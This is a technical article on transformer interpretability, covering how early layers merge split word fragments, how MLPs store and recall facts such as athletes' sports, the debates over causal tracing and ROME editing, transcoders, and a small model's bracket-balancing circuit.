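When both runs have the same last fragment, its vector starts out identical, so any later difference at that position must have come through attention. When they share the first fragment instead, attention can move the same information from it, and the difference lies mainly in what the MLP does with the last fragment.

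Using words that share their last fragment also avoids a false negative, which Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate with an invented circuit. A head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron that needs both words predicts "Prize". If an experimenter patches the head's output into a run on random words, the patch has no effect because "Peace" is missing too, and the head looks irrelevant. With "po" + "or" and "err" + "or", both runs already contain the other input, "or".

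Busigin and Pinter copied one component's output at the last fragment from the successful run into the failed run. They then measured how close the result came to the successful word:

$$\text{gap closed} = \frac{c_{\text{patched}} - c_{\text{failed}}}{c_{\text{successful}} - c_{\text{failed}}}$$

Each $c$ is the similarity to the successful word's single-token representation. Before patching, $c$ averaged about 0.43 in the failed run and 0.95 in the successful one.

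When the two words began with different fragments, patching the attention output of Layer 1 (the second layer, since numbering starts at zero) closed 53% of the gap, more than patching any other single component. No MLP output closed more than 28%. For example, replacing this one attention vector in the run on "err" + "or" with the vector from the "poor" run moves the model about halfway to "poor". When the two words began with the same fragment, patching the Layer 1 attention output closed 1% of the gap, while patching the MLP output of the same layer closed 53%.

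Patching the attention output also raised the model's agreement with the whole word's top prediction from 3.5% to 27.6%, compared with 60.4% for the successful splits. A patch from an unrelated word raised it to only 3.9%.

Early attention also moves information between ordinary words, so they repeated the attention experiment on 1,000 two-word sequences such as "the cat" and "a cat". They used a slightly different measure because two words have no single-token version to compare against. The patch closed 6.2% of the gap, compared with 50.8% for split words on the same measure, which is good evidence that the effect isn't just a general property of early attention. A harder control would use pairs like "social security", which are whole words but still need combining.

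Much of the attention effect comes from three of the layer's 32 heads. Patching head 27 alone closed 17% of the gap, and patching heads 24 and 28 together closed 7%. Patching all three closed 39%, more than the 24% sum, so their contributions reinforce each other. Their output is specific to the first fragment and only slightly aligned with the input vector for the whole word, with an average cosine similarity of 0.053, so later computation must turn that output into the word.

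### Why patching the attention pattern changed almost nothing

Busigin and Pinter also patched the parts of these heads separately. Nearly all the effect came from the value vectors at the first fragment. Patching the queries, keys or attention patterns made almost no difference.

It would be easy to conclude that the patterns don't matter, but the experiment doesn't show that. Number the start-of-text token 0 and the two fragments 1 and 2, and write $v_j$ for what the OV circuit produces from position $j$. At the last fragment, a head writes

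$$h_2 = a_{20}v_0 + a_{21}v_1 + a_{22}v_2$$

Suppose the weight $a_{21}$ is 0.6 in both runs. Patching the pattern replaces 0.6 with 0.6 and changes nothing. Patching the value replaces the vector for "err" with the vector for "po", and the head's output changes by

$$\Delta h_2 = 0.6\,\left(v_1^{\text{po}} - v_1^{\text{err}}\right)$$

If $a_{21}$ were zero, the value patch would have no effect either, so its success implies that the heads do attend to the first fragment.

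Patching can only detect what differs between two runs. Heimersheim and Nanda give the example of "Angela Merkel is the leader of" and "Joe Biden is the leader of". Patching between these prompts finds the components that distinguish Merkel from Biden, but misses those that recognise a political leader or determine that the answer is a country, because they do the same thing in both runs. The 1% result for attention has a similar explanation. When two words share their first fragment, the Layer 1 attention outputs at the last fragment are almost the same. Their average cosine similarity is 0.95, compared with 0.74 for words with different first fragments. Replacing one output with the other could hardly have changed much, however important attention is.

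The attention patterns of these heads can show where the information comes from, but not why the model reconstructs "poor" and fails on "error", because swapping the two patterns doesn't change the outcome, even if they differ.

Testing whether the attention itself is necessary requires blocking it. In *Word Recovery in Large Language Models Enables Character-Level Tokenization Robustness*, Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) did this in three newer models, Gemma 2 9B, Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.2 3B. They fed in questions one character at a time and measured what share of the usual tokens they could decode from the residual stream. At the best layer, this was between 51% and 97%, depending on the model and the benchmark. When they stopped characters of the same token from attending to each other in the first five layers, the share fell in every model. Blocking this attention from an early layer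 onwards also substantially reduced accuracy on the questions, while blocking it only in later layers had much less effect.

Attention within a word seems to be necessary, at least for text split into single characters. The size of the effect is harder to interpret, because the blocked attention weight goes to other positions and may bring in unhelpful information. The mask, as defined, also stops each character from attending to itself.

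### Does the MLP compose the word or look it up?

Kaplan and colleagues describe a second stage, after attention has gathered the fragments, in which the MLPs retrieve the word from an "inner lexicon" in their weights. Their account builds on the view of MLPs as key-value memories. Busigin and Pinter argue instead that the MLP composes the word by a continuous transformation.

They first showed that the Layer 1 MLP matters by replacing its output at the last fragment with zeros. This lowered canonicity from 0.95 to 0.78, the largest drop for any MLP, though zeroing the Layer 0 MLP caused a similar drop. Zeroing an MLP after Layer 3 had almost no effect. They then multiplied the Layer 1 MLP's output by a factor $\alpha$ between 0 and 4. Canonicity rose smoothly from 0.78 at $\alpha = 0$ to 0.95 at $\alpha = 1$ and then declined. They found no threshold, step or plateau, and took this to rule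 out that the MLP retrieves a discrete entry.

The scaling test doesn't support that conclusion. It changes the MLP's output after the MLP has computed it, so it measures how the rest of the network responds to more or less of a given vector. A vector from a lookup table would respond in much the same way. Suppose the stream contains a vector $r$, the MLP looks up a stored vector $m$ of the same length at right angles to $r$, and the correct representation is $r + m$. Leaving out the later layers, the similarity is

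$$\cos(r + \alpha m,\; r + m) = \frac{1 + \alpha}{\sqrt{2}\,\sqrt{1 + \alpha^2}}$$

| $\alpha$ | 0 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity | 0.71 | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.86 |

This curve also rises smoothly to a peak at 1 and then declines, even though the MLP in the example only retrieves a stored entry. A better test would scale the MLP's input, for example by gradually strengthening the signal from the three heads, and check whether the MLP's output changes gradually or jumps.

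The two positions may also be closer than they sound. Kaplan and colleagues call their lexicon "soft" because the model combines several vectors to form a word and may store it in more than one layer. That isn't the discrete lookup that Busigin and Pinter argue against. Gurnee and colleagues' neurons, which pick out "social security" only in combination, also fit a graded process better than a dictionary with one entry per word. The model probably does combine fragments in some graded way, but the scaling curve adds little evidence for this.

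### Longer words and other models

Words with more tokens take more layers to combine, though not many more. Busigin and Pinter split words into up to six tokens and compared pairs that differ only in the first token, such as "ant" + "ic" + "ipa" + "tion" and "part" + "ic" + "ipa" + "tion". This time they patched the whole residual stream at the last token, one layer at a time. The patch closed 80% of the gap by Layer 2 for two-token words, Layer 5 for three-token words and Layer 6 for six-token words.

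These layers are earlier than the ones where Kaplan and colleagues could decode most words, but the two results are compatible. A successful patch at Layer 2 shows that the last position already holds enough information for later layers to finish combining the fragments, even if its hidden state doesn't yet resemble that of the whole word.

In longer words, the middle fragments also pass information along. In the successful run, Busigin and Pinter replaced the vectors at all the middle positions with those from the failed run. The middle tokens were the same in both runs, so the vectors could differ only in the information they carried from the first fragment. Canonicity at the last fragment fell by up to 9% in three-token words and 21% in five-token words. A head that attends from "tion" to "ipa" may therefore be collecting information about "part".

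They found the same two stages in all twelve models they tested, from eight families. The number of layers depended on how the model represents position:

| Position encoding | Models | Gap closed by patching the stream after Layer 1 | First layer to reach 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotary | 6 | 52–83% | 1–3 |
| ALiBi (lowers attention scores in proportion to distance) | 1 | 51% | 5 |
| A learned vector for each position | 5 | 2–26% | 5–10 |

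*Two-token words with different first fragments.*

Size doesn't explain the split, since Pythia-6.9B (rotary) reaches 80% at Layer 3 and OPT-6.7B (learned positions) at Layer 10. Busigin and Pinter suggest that rotary encoding and ALiBi let a head pick out the previous token directly, while a model with learned positions must first compute which position precedes the current one. They haven't tested this, and with twelve models from eight families, other differences between the families could explain the split.

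The GPT-2 results are a reason for caution when inferring a layer's function from where it attends. Kamoda and colleagues showed that some first-layer heads in GPT-2 small favour nearby, matching fragments, which looks like detokenization. In GPT-2 Large and XL, however, patching the entire residual stream at the last fragment, after two full layers, closed only 2.3% of the gap. The models differ in size, so this isn't a direct contradiction. But if the larger models have similar heads, those heads aren't enough to determine the word after two layers.

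### Words that the tokenizer always splits

Canonicity compares a split word with its single-token version, so Busigin and Pinter used only words that the model normally reads whole. In training, "poor" mostly appeared as one token and rarely as "po" + "or". Llama 2's tokenizer always splits "Northeastern", however, as it does rare words, technical terms and many names. Detokenization probably matters most for these words, but Busigin and Pinter acknowledge that their method can't test them. They also note that a split word might work well through a representation unlike the single-token one, which canonicity would count as a failure.

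The evidence on naturally split words comes from decoding. Besides Kaplan and colleagues' 77.4%, Mehta, Subramani and colleagues studied fourteen languages in *Defragmenting Language Models* (2026). They were looking for new items to add to a model's vocabulary, and used a repetition prompt like Kaplan and colleagues' to decode partial and whole words. They found that models often built words up from the front. In "L" + "ay" + "la", they could decode "Lay" at the second token in the first layer, and "Layla" at the last token in the fifth. They saw this in languages from English to Gujarati.

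This looks a lot like the process in artificially split words, with early layers merging fragments from left to right. But decoding shows only that a representation of the word is present at some layer, not what attention and the MLP each contributed to it. We can reasonably expect the same two stages in "northeastern", but so far this is an extrapolation from words like "poor".

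## What do MLP sublayers store, and how do later layers use it?

Given the prompt "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of", a good model predicts "basketball". Attention can bring "Michael" to the position of "Jordan", but neither token means basketball. The weights must store the link between the full name and the sport, and most of the evidence suggests that it is in the MLPs. It is less clear how they store it, and researchers still disagree about whether MLPs compose or retrieve even a word like "poor".

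### Neurons as entries in a memory

The standard account comes from Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*. Write $k_i$ for the input weights of neuron $i$ (a column of $W_{\text{in}}$) and $v_i$ for its output weights (a row of $W_{\text{out}}$). The MLP formula then becomes a sum over neurons:

$$\text{MLP}(x) = \sum_i g(x \cdot k_i)\, v_i$$

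Each neuron acts as one entry in a memory. The MLP compares the current vector $x$ with the neuron's "key" $k_i$, and adds its "value" $v_i$ to the residual stream in proportion to the match. (These are different from the keys and values in attention.)

Suppose an MLP has three neurons, and $x$ has dot products of 1.5, −0.4 and 0.2 with their keys. If $g$ sets negative numbers to zero, the output is $1.5v_1 + 0.2v_3$. In Geva and colleagues' illustration, one key matches text that describes a period of time and ends in "a", and its value favours the token "while". If the first neuron had this key and value, the MLP would mostly push the model towards "while".

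The formula holds for any MLP, even one with random weights, so it doesn't show that the entries mean anything. To test whether they do, Geva and colleagues sampled 160 neurons from a 16-layer model trained on Wikipedia text. For each neuron, they collected the 25 training passages that activated it most, and a graduate student looked for patterns that occurred in at least three of them. Every neuron had at least one such pattern, and the average was 3.6. In the first nine layers, the patterns were mostly shallow, such as text ending in "substitutes". Later layers had more patterns based on meaning, such as passages about TV shows.

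To test the values, Geva and colleagues multiplied each one by the model's output matrix to find the token it favoured most, then checked whether that token came next in the passage that activated the neuron most strongly. The match rate was close to zero in layers 1 to 10 but rose to 3.5% from layer 11 on, far above the 0.0004% expected by chance. They suggest that early layers may represent tokens in different directions from the output matrix, in which case the test could not have worked there. So for early layers, the study shows that the keys match recognisable patterns, but it's unclear what the values add.

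The word "memory" is also misleading because the model retrieves many entries at once rather than one at a time. Between 10% and 50% of the 4,096 neurons in a layer were active on a typical input. In at least 68% of cases, the whole sublayer's highest-scoring token was not the highest-scoring token of any single neuron.

### Following one fact through the network

In *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023) traced how GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, two older open models, complete prompts like "Beats Music is owned by" with "Apple". Here "Beats Music" is the subject, "is owned by" the relation and "Apple" the attribute. For each model, they used about 1,200 prompts that it completes correctly, and they found three steps in the recall.

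In the first step, the early MLPs add information about the subject to the vector at the last subject token, "Music". Geva and colleagues multiplied this vector by the output matrix, took the 50 highest-scoring tokens and measured what share of them occur in Wikipedia paragraphs about the subject, ignoring common words. For "Iron Man", the top tokens included "Marvel", "Stark" and "armor". The share rose to almost 50% in the later layers, compared with 4% for the average of the subject's input vectors in GPT-2 XL. They then zeroed the MLP outputs at this position in ten consecutive layers. When those layers were early ones, the share fell by about 88%, while zeroing attention outputs instead lowered it by less than 30%. Zeroing ten sublayers is crude, and some of the drop may come from general damage to the model, but the gap between the MLP and attention results is large.

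In the second step, information about the relation reaches the final position. Geva and colleagues tested this by blocking attention from the final position to chosen tokens in a window of nine layers (five in GPT-J). They set the attention scores for those tokens to minus infinity before the softmax, which makes the attention weights zero. Blocking the non-subject tokens lowered the probability of the correct attribute by 35–45%. Blocking the subject tokens lowered it by up to 60%, and this drop came in later layers. So the final position receives the relation first and the subject afterwards.

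In the third step, attention heads at the final position extract the attribute. In 68.2% of the GPT-2 XL prompts, the output of at least one attention sublayer favoured the correct attribute over every other token. The output of at least one MLP sublayer did so in 31.3%. When Geva and colleagues blocked attention to the subject, the share for attention sublayers fell to 30.2%. The heads do more than copy the top-ranked token from the subject's enriched vector. Just before extraction, the attribute ranked about 1,000th on average among the tokens that this vector favoured, and the attention output moved it to first place.

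Enrichment matters for this last step. The extraction rate fell by up to half when the attention sublayers received the subject's vectors from early layers instead of the enriched ones.

Attention layers also seem to store some facts in their own weights, in addition to moving facts stored in MLPs. Geva and colleagues found that in 30.2% of the extraction events in GPT-2 XL, and 39.3% in GPT-J, there was a head whose OV circuit maps one of the subject's own tokens almost directly to the attribute.

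### The athlete study

In December 2023, Google DeepMind's interpretability team published a more detailed study of a narrower task. They took 1,500 athletes whose sport Pythia 2.8B predicts with more than 50% probability, all of whom play baseball, basketball or American football. They reduced the model's computation on this task to three stages:

1. Attention heads in layers 0 and 1 add information about the first name to the vector at the surname.
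2. The MLPs in layers 2 to 6 convert this into a vector from which a linear classifier can read the sport.
3. Later heads, mainly head 20 of layer 16, attend from the end of the prompt to the surname and move the sport to the final position.

To test the third stage, they replaced everything from layer 16 onwards with a linear classifier built from that head's OV circuit and the output vectors of the three sports. The classifier was right for 98% of the athletes. They also removed attention outputs from layer 2 onwards, and this made only a small difference. With both simplifications, accuracy was about 85% when they read the sport after layer 6, and up to 94% when they included more MLPs.

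For two-token names, they also froze the attention patterns in the first two layers, using the same average weights for every athlete. Accuracy hardly changed. This simplified model therefore still usually distinguishes baseball players from basketball players, even though their attention patterns are identical.

In this example, the sport first becomes easy to read in MLPs, which have no attention pattern, after the surname attends to the first name and before a later head attends to the surname. Someone who had only the attention patterns could see those two steps and reasonably guess that the model is putting the name together, but they couldn't tell whether it looks up the sport. The same patterns would be consistent with a model that looks up the athlete's nationality, or one that looks up nothing and only passes the name along.

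### Why a full name needs a logical AND

After the first stage, the vector at the surname is roughly a sum of one vector for the first name and one for the surname. Suppose the model tried to read "plays basketball" from this sum with a single direction $u$. The scores would have to satisfy

$$u\cdot(\text{Michael} + \text{Jordan}) + u\cdot(\text{Tim} + \text{Duncan}) = u\cdot(\text{Michael} + \text{Duncan}) + u\cdot(\text{Tim} + \text{Jordan})$$

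since both sides contain the same four terms. If Michael Jordan and Tim Duncan both score above some threshold, then "Michael Duncan" or "Tim Jordan" must score above it too. To avoid this, the model needs a logical AND, which responds to "Michael" and "Jordan" together but not to either with some other name.

A single MLP neuron can compute one AND, as with "R" and "alph" in "Ralph", but it can't compute two cleanly. A neuron's input is a linear function of the sum of the first-name and last-name vectors, so a neuron that is active for both Michael Jordan and Tim Duncan must also be active for at least one of Michael Duncan and Tim Jordan. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues call this the "parallelogram constraint" in *Circuit Tracing* (2025). Using one neuron per athlete would avoid the problem, but a model would soon run out of neurons.

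Google DeepMind's team considered two ways around this:

- **Single-step detokenization.** Each neuron computes a rough AND for several athletes at once and makes some mistakes. Each athlete activates a different set of neurons, whose outputs agree on the right facts while the mistakes mostly cancel out. All of this could happen in one layer.
- **Hash and lookup.** The first few MLPs turn each full name into a vector nearly unrelated to that of any other name, even one that shares a token with it. Programmers call such a scrambled code a hash. Later neurons then recognise the hashes. The parallelogram constraint no longer applies, because the vector is no longer a sum of two names, so one neuron could respond to every basketball player.

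They deliberately stated both hypotheses in a strong form, so that experiments could refute them.

| Hypothesis | Prediction | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Single-step | MLPs 2 to 6 do not depend on each other's outputs | Ablating the paths between them reduced performance, especially paths from MLP 2 |
| Single-step | The same neurons matter for every fact about a person | For nine facts about Michael Jordan, the neurons' effects were almost uncorrelated, except for two facts that were both years |
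| Single-step | The neurons that write the sport for the later head compute the AND themselves | They accounted for only about 23% of the AND signal (median) |
| Hash and lookup | The sport is unreadable until the lookup layers | A classifier's accuracy rose fairly smoothly from layer to layer, with a larger step between layers 4 and 5 |
| Hash and lookup | Early MLPs treat known and unknown names alike | Known names produced larger MLP outputs |
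| Hash and lookup | Early MLPs break up the sum of the two names | Most MLP outputs went 60–70% of the way, compared with 20–40% for MLPs with shuffled weights |

The 23% figure comes from a measure they call non-linear excess. Write $E$ for a neuron's average activation, $M$ for "the first name is Michael" and $J$ for "the surname is Jordan":

$$\text{excess} = E(M, J) - E(\text{not } M, J) - E(M, \text{not } J) + E(\text{not } M, \text{not } J)$$

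This excess is 0 for a neuron that just adds the two signals and positive for one that responds to their combination. It was measured before and after each neuron's nonlinearity. If the excess is already present before the nonlinearity, some earlier neuron computed the AND and this one only passes it on. Most of the excess was already present at that point, which suggests that earlier neurons carry out an important intermediate step.

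These results are strong evidence against single-step detokenization. The path ablation is the weakest of the three tests, because it would also do damage if MLP 2 only rescaled the name vectors in a way that later MLPs depend on. The team is wary of relying too much on the excess measure, which takes differences of differences and required several subjective choices. But it would be surprising if all three tests were misleading in the same direction.

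The strong form of hash and lookup is false too, since the first MLPs already carry some information about the sport. A weaker version, in which the early MLPs partly scramble the name and partly look it up, fits the evidence but is very hard to test. In one attempt, the team removed the part of each athlete's vector that lay in the space spanned by the other athletes' vectors. One neuron could still separate baseball players from the rest slightly better than chance. This result doesn't distinguish the hypotheses. The team first thought the neuron responded to something unique in each player's vector, which would support hashing, but later realised that a shared "plays baseball" direction could also survive the removal.

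This layer 5 neuron is the most readable component they found. Its AUROC for separating baseball players from other athletes was 0.89, and replacing its activation with its average raised the model's loss on baseball players from 0.167 to 0.284. But on Wikipedia text it also activated on unrelated words, such as "External" in "External links".

The team concluded that they had mostly failed to reverse-engineer the lookup. One likely reason is that the network has few general rules to represent. Knowing that Tim Duncan plays basketball doesn't help anyone work out what sport George Brett plays, so a network has to memorise each case separately, and its intermediate steps don't need to correspond to anything a person would recognise.

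### Locating facts by causal tracing

Another approach sets aside how the neurons compute a fact and asks which layer stores it. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, introduced causal tracing, a form of activation patching, for this purpose. It involves three runs of the model:

1. A clean run on a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", which the model completes with "Seattle".
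2. A corrupted run on the same prompt, with random noise added to the input vectors of "The Space Needle", so that the model usually gets it wrong.
3. A run with the same noise, in which the experimenter restores one internal value from the clean run.

The effect of that internal value is the probability of "Seattle" in the third run minus its probability in the second. Across 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, the noise lowered the probability of the correct answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring the residual stream at the last subject token in layer 15 recovered 8.7 points. Restoring only MLP outputs at that token had a peak effect of 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention outputs. Meng and colleagues concluded that MLPs in the middle layers retrieve facts about the subject at its last token.

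They then tried to confirm this by editing the weights. Their method, ROME, treats $W_{\text{out}}$ in one layer as a memory. Let $k_*$ be the neuron activations for "Space Needle", and $v_*$ an MLP output that makes the model say "Paris". The new matrix is

$$\hat{W}_{\text{out}} = W_{\text{out}} + \frac{C^{-1}k_*^\top\,(v_* - k_* W_{\text{out}})}{k_* C^{-1} k_*^\top}$$

where $C$ describes how neuron activations vary together on ordinary text. Multiplying by $k_*$ shows that the new matrix returns exactly $v_*$ for the Space Needle. Among the changes that do this, it is the one that disturbs the layer's other stored items least. On a standard test, the edited model gave the new answer 99.8% of the time.

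### Does a successful edit show where a fact is?

Changing a fact by editing a layer doesn't necessarily mean the fact was stored there. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) tested this for 652 facts in GPT-J by editing each fact at several layers and comparing the success of each edit with the effect that causal tracing found at the same layer. The correlation was −0.13 at layer 6, the usual choice for ROME in this model, and close to zero at most other layers. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variance in edit success, and adding the tracing results raised this to 94.8%.

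Those two percentages are less striking than they seem. ROME's average success was above 96% at every layer tested except the last, so little variation between facts was left to explain, and the 94.7% probably reflects mostly the last layer's failure. But this near-uniform success is a problem for localization, because an edit that works at almost any layer can't show where the fact was stored. The finding also extends to other editing methods and to related tasks such as erasing a fact, where tracing explained at most another 3.2% of the variance.

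Hase and colleagues suggest that an edit in one layer can override what other layers add to the residual stream. This fits an earlier conjecture by Meng and colleagues that any of the middle MLPs could store a given fact equally well.

*Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* (2025) extends the objection beyond facts about the world to edits meant to make a model more truthful at a chosen set of locations. The evidence for those locations looked strong at first, but disappeared when the comparison used the best possible edits instead.

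Causal tracing also has problems. *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026) reports that rephrasing a prompt about the Eiffel Tower moved the traced location of "Paris" between layers 12, 16 and 20. If the method located a stored fact, the layer shouldn't depend this much on the wording. *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?* (2024) found similar traces for grammatical patterns, so they aren't specific to facts. In the same paper, editing a model to change the verb after "the authors" from "are" to "is" didn't carry over to "the pilots". The edit looks more like a change to a link between particular words than to a general rule of grammar.

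But the mismatch between tracing and editing isn't universal. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) compared tracing and editing in two models that fill in masked words instead of predicting text from left to right. The correlation between them across layers was 0.98 in one model and 0.33 in the other.

Choe, Cho and colleagues (2025) applied causal tracing to 17 models in *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* In most GPT and LLaMA models, early MLPs had the largest effects at the last subject token. In Qwen models, restoring the outputs of early attention sublayers also had a large effect, and zeroing these sublayers reduced the number of relevant words among the model's predictions. Choe and colleagues conclude that Qwen models store many of their facts in early attention.

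A third experiment suggests the opposite. It restored the clean state but kept one kind of sublayer at its corrupted values, in the layers where that sublayer's effects were most concentrated. In Qwen2.5 1.5B, keeping the MLPs corrupted removed 84% of the restored effect, while keeping attention corrupted removed only 8%. Choe and colleagues argue that this method fails to suppress attention properly, because information can take other routes.

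However, early attention also moves information about the rest of the name to the last subject token, which could explain the result more simply. Causal tracing adds noise to the whole name, so restoring early attention outputs recovers the parts of the name that the noise obscured. This would produce a large effect even if the MLPs stored every fact. To show that attention stores the fact, an experiment would have to separate storing the fact from moving the name.

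The evidence still supports the fairly modest claim that, in most of the models researchers have studied, early and middle MLPs do much of the processing that turns a subject's name into information about the subject, mainly at the name's last token. Hase and colleagues themselves credit causal tracing with helping to reveal this. There is much less reason to think that a particular fact is stored in one layer, let alone one neuron.

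### How an MLP can hold many facts

Recent theory gives a reason to expect facts to be spread out. A neuron in GPT-2 small has 768 input weights and 768 output weights, so storing one fact per neuron would cost 1,536 weights each. Garcia, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *MLPs are Hebbians*, show that an MLP can do much better by storing facts on top of one another. The idea is easiest to see with a single matrix that adds up all the pairs of keys and values:

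$$W = \sum_t k_t^\top v_t, \qquad k_i W = (k_i \cdot k_i)\, v_i + \sum_{t \neq i} (k_i \cdot k_t)\, v_t$$

When the model looks up fact $i$, it gets the right value plus some interference from every other fact. If the keys are nearly at right angles, the interference is small enough that the right value can still be recovered. Garcia and colleagues prove that an MLP is equivalent to this kind of memory once the nonlinearity has transformed the keys. With $P$ parameters, their construction stores a number of facts proportional to $P/\log P$, the best possible rate. In such a memory, a single neuron contributes to many facts and no neuron stores a fact by itself, which would help explain why the athlete study found so few readable neurons.

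Their work also shows how much the lookup depends on the output of attention. They inserted an MLP that already stored a set of facts into a small transformer, and gave it sequences with one relevant token among irrelevant ones. The MLP returned the right value for every clean key, but the transformer still made mistakes because attention had mixed in some of the irrelevant tokens. The transformer became reliable only when the right answer beat the next-best one by a comfortable margin. So the lookup can fail even when attention puts most of its weight on the right token.

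These constructed systems show what transformers can do more than what trained language models actually do. In an earlier version of the work, *Constructing Efficient Fact-Storing MLPs for Transformers* (2025), a transformer used its inserted MLP with over 99% accuracy, but only after the researchers removed the residual connections and fixed the attention layer's value and output matrices so that they passed vectors through unchanged.

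### Transcoders

If single neurons are hard to read, one option is to replace the MLP with something more readable. A transcoder is a wider network trained to imitate an MLP while using only a few of its units at a time. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024) defines it, in the notation used here, as

$$z = \text{ReLU}(x W_{\text{enc}} + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \text{TC}(x) = z W_{\text{dec}} + b_{\text{dec}}$$

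and trains it to minimise

$$\lVert \text{MLP}(x) - \text{TC}(x) \rVert^2 + \lambda \lVert z \rVert_1$$

The first term rewards copying the MLP's output, and the second penalises activity in $z$ so that most of its entries are zero. Each entry is a candidate feature with its own input and output weights, much like a neuron. A transcoder approximates the step from the MLP's input to its output, whereas a sparse autoencoder, an older tool that also uses a few features at a time, only re-describes a vector the model has already computed. Transcoders are therefore better suited to studying what the MLP does, which is one reason *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability* (2025) recommends that researchers switch to them.

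Ameisen and colleagues, at Anthropic, trained a version whose features can write to several later layers. When they replaced every MLP in an 18-layer model with it, the top prediction matched the original model's on 50% of a varied set of prompts. On the Michael Jordan prompt, they found two paths to "basketball". One starts from "plays" and "sport" and promotes sports in general, and the other starts from the name and promotes basketball. At "Jordan", a layer 1 feature responds to the pair "Michael Jordan", but features for other celebrities are also active, as are some that respond to unrelated text. The athlete study's results were similarly messy. The method holds attention patterns fixed at their values from the original run, so it can show what information heads carry to the final position but not why the heads attended where they did.

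A transcoder can copy an MLP's output without computing it in the same way, so its features may not correspond to anything in the MLP. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026) examined 13 open transcoders and found that many features closely match a single neuron in both their input and output weights. In late layers, these neuron-like features account for over half of all feature activity. Across transcoders with 32,000 features trained from different random starting points, about 94% of the neuron-like features reappeared, compared with about 9% of the rest. The neuron-like features also tracked how the MLP's output responds to small changes in its input, while the others mostly didn't.

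This has made neurons look more interpretable than their reputation suggests. *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) reports a similar result. Shabalin and Piotrowski found that a neuron's strongest activations are about as easy to interpret as a transcoder feature's, but its weaker ones are less so. They also kept only the most active neurons in MLPs and added a trained linear correction. This preserved the model's predictions better than transcoders did, even though transcoders reproduced the MLP's output vector more accurately.

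Early layers are the difficult case because neuron-like features are rare there and transcoders have an advantage on word pairs, which early layers combine. Shabalin and Piotrowski searched for the best unit for each of 1,500 two-word phrases. The best transcoder feature's strongest example contained the right phrase for 76% of the phrases, while the best neuron's almost never did in ordinary MLPs. A transcoder may therefore supply a readable feature for a pair like "Michael Jordan" where no single neuron would, but the evidence that the MLP really computes the feature is weakest for this type.

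## How does a small transformer check brackets, and how well does the explanation hold up?

A short rule determines whether any string of brackets balances, whereas a model has to memorise facts about athletes one by one. Researchers can therefore explain every step of how a model checks brackets, from the first attention pattern to the answer, and test each one. The most thorough attempt is *Causal Scrubbing*, a 2022 project by Redwood Research, an AI safety non-profit.

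The model has three layers with two attention heads each. It reads a string of up to 40 round brackets and classifies it as balanced or unbalanced. Unlike in most language models, every position can attend in both directions. The answer comes out at position 0, which holds a special start token, and the brackets begin at position 1. On random strings, about 26% of them balanced, the model is right 99.99% of the time. The researchers set aside a collection of trickier strings, on which the model performs poorly, so their explanation covers only the random ones.

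### The rule, in shares instead of counts

A string of brackets is balanced if it has as many opening brackets as closing ones and, reading from the right, the opening brackets never outnumber the closing ones. An equivalent test reads from the left, but this model works from the right, probably because it produces its answer at the left end.

The model seems to track shares instead of counts. Let $p_i$ be the share of opening brackets from position $i$ to the end of the string. The two conditions become:

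- **Count test:** $p_1 = 1/2$.
- **Horizon test:** $p_i \le 1/2$ at every position.

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "(())": share $p_i$ | 1/2 | 1/3 | 0 | 0 | Passes both tests |
| "(())": $2p_i - 1$ | 0 | −1/3 | −1 | −1 | |
| "())(": share $p_i$ | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1 | Fails the horizon test at position 4 |
| "())(": $2p_i - 1$ | 0 | −1/3 | 0 | 1 | |

The second string has two brackets of each kind, so a model that only counted would accept it. Some one-layer models learn only the count test, according to *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (2025). The sign of $2p_i - 1$ gives the verdict at each position, and any value above zero is a failure.

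### How one head computes the share

Head 0.0, the first head of the first layer (both numbers count from zero), does most of the bracket checking. From each position $i$, it attends roughly evenly to that position and every later one. If the string has $n$ brackets and the attention is perfectly even, each of these positions gets a weight of $1/(n-i+1)$.

The team also computed what the head's OV circuit produces from each kind of bracket. The result hardly depends on where the bracket is, so one vector, $h_{\text{open}}$, can stand for every opening bracket and another, $h_{\text{close}}$, for every closing one. A share $p_i$ of the attention falls on opening brackets and the rest on closing ones, so the head writes

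$$h_i = p_i\, h_{\text{open}} + (1 - p_i)\, h_{\text{close}} = \frac{h_{\text{open}} + h_{\text{close}}}{2} + (2p_i - 1)\,\frac{h_{\text{open}} - h_{\text{close}}}{2}$$

The first term on the right is the same for every string. It is also small if the two vectors have similar lengths and point in opposite directions, and their cosine similarity is in fact −0.995. That leaves

$$h_i \approx (2p_i - 1)\,\frac{h_{\text{open}} - h_{\text{close}}}{2}$$

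The head therefore writes one fixed vector multiplied by the number in the table. For "())(" it writes nothing at position 1 and the full vector at position 4.

The attention plot shows only that attention is spread evenly, which matters because it makes the output an average over the right set of brackets. The OV circuit produces the contrast between opening and closing brackets.

The derivation has a gap: the formula is established only at positions holding an opening bracket, where the team found that attention doesn't depend on the type of bracket attended to. These positions are enough for the rule. Reading from the right, opening brackets can only begin to outnumber closing brackets at an opening bracket, so any failure shows up at one of these positions.

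### From shares to a verdict

In the team's account, the MLPs in the first two layers convert the shares into pass or fail results. The count test needs a nonlinearity because it has to accept $p_1 = 1/2$ and reject values on either side, and a linear readout of $p_1$ can't be higher at 1/2 than at both 1/4 and 3/4. Two neurons would be enough, one active when $2p_1 - 1$ is positive and the other when it is negative, since both are inactive only when $p_1$ is exactly 1/2.

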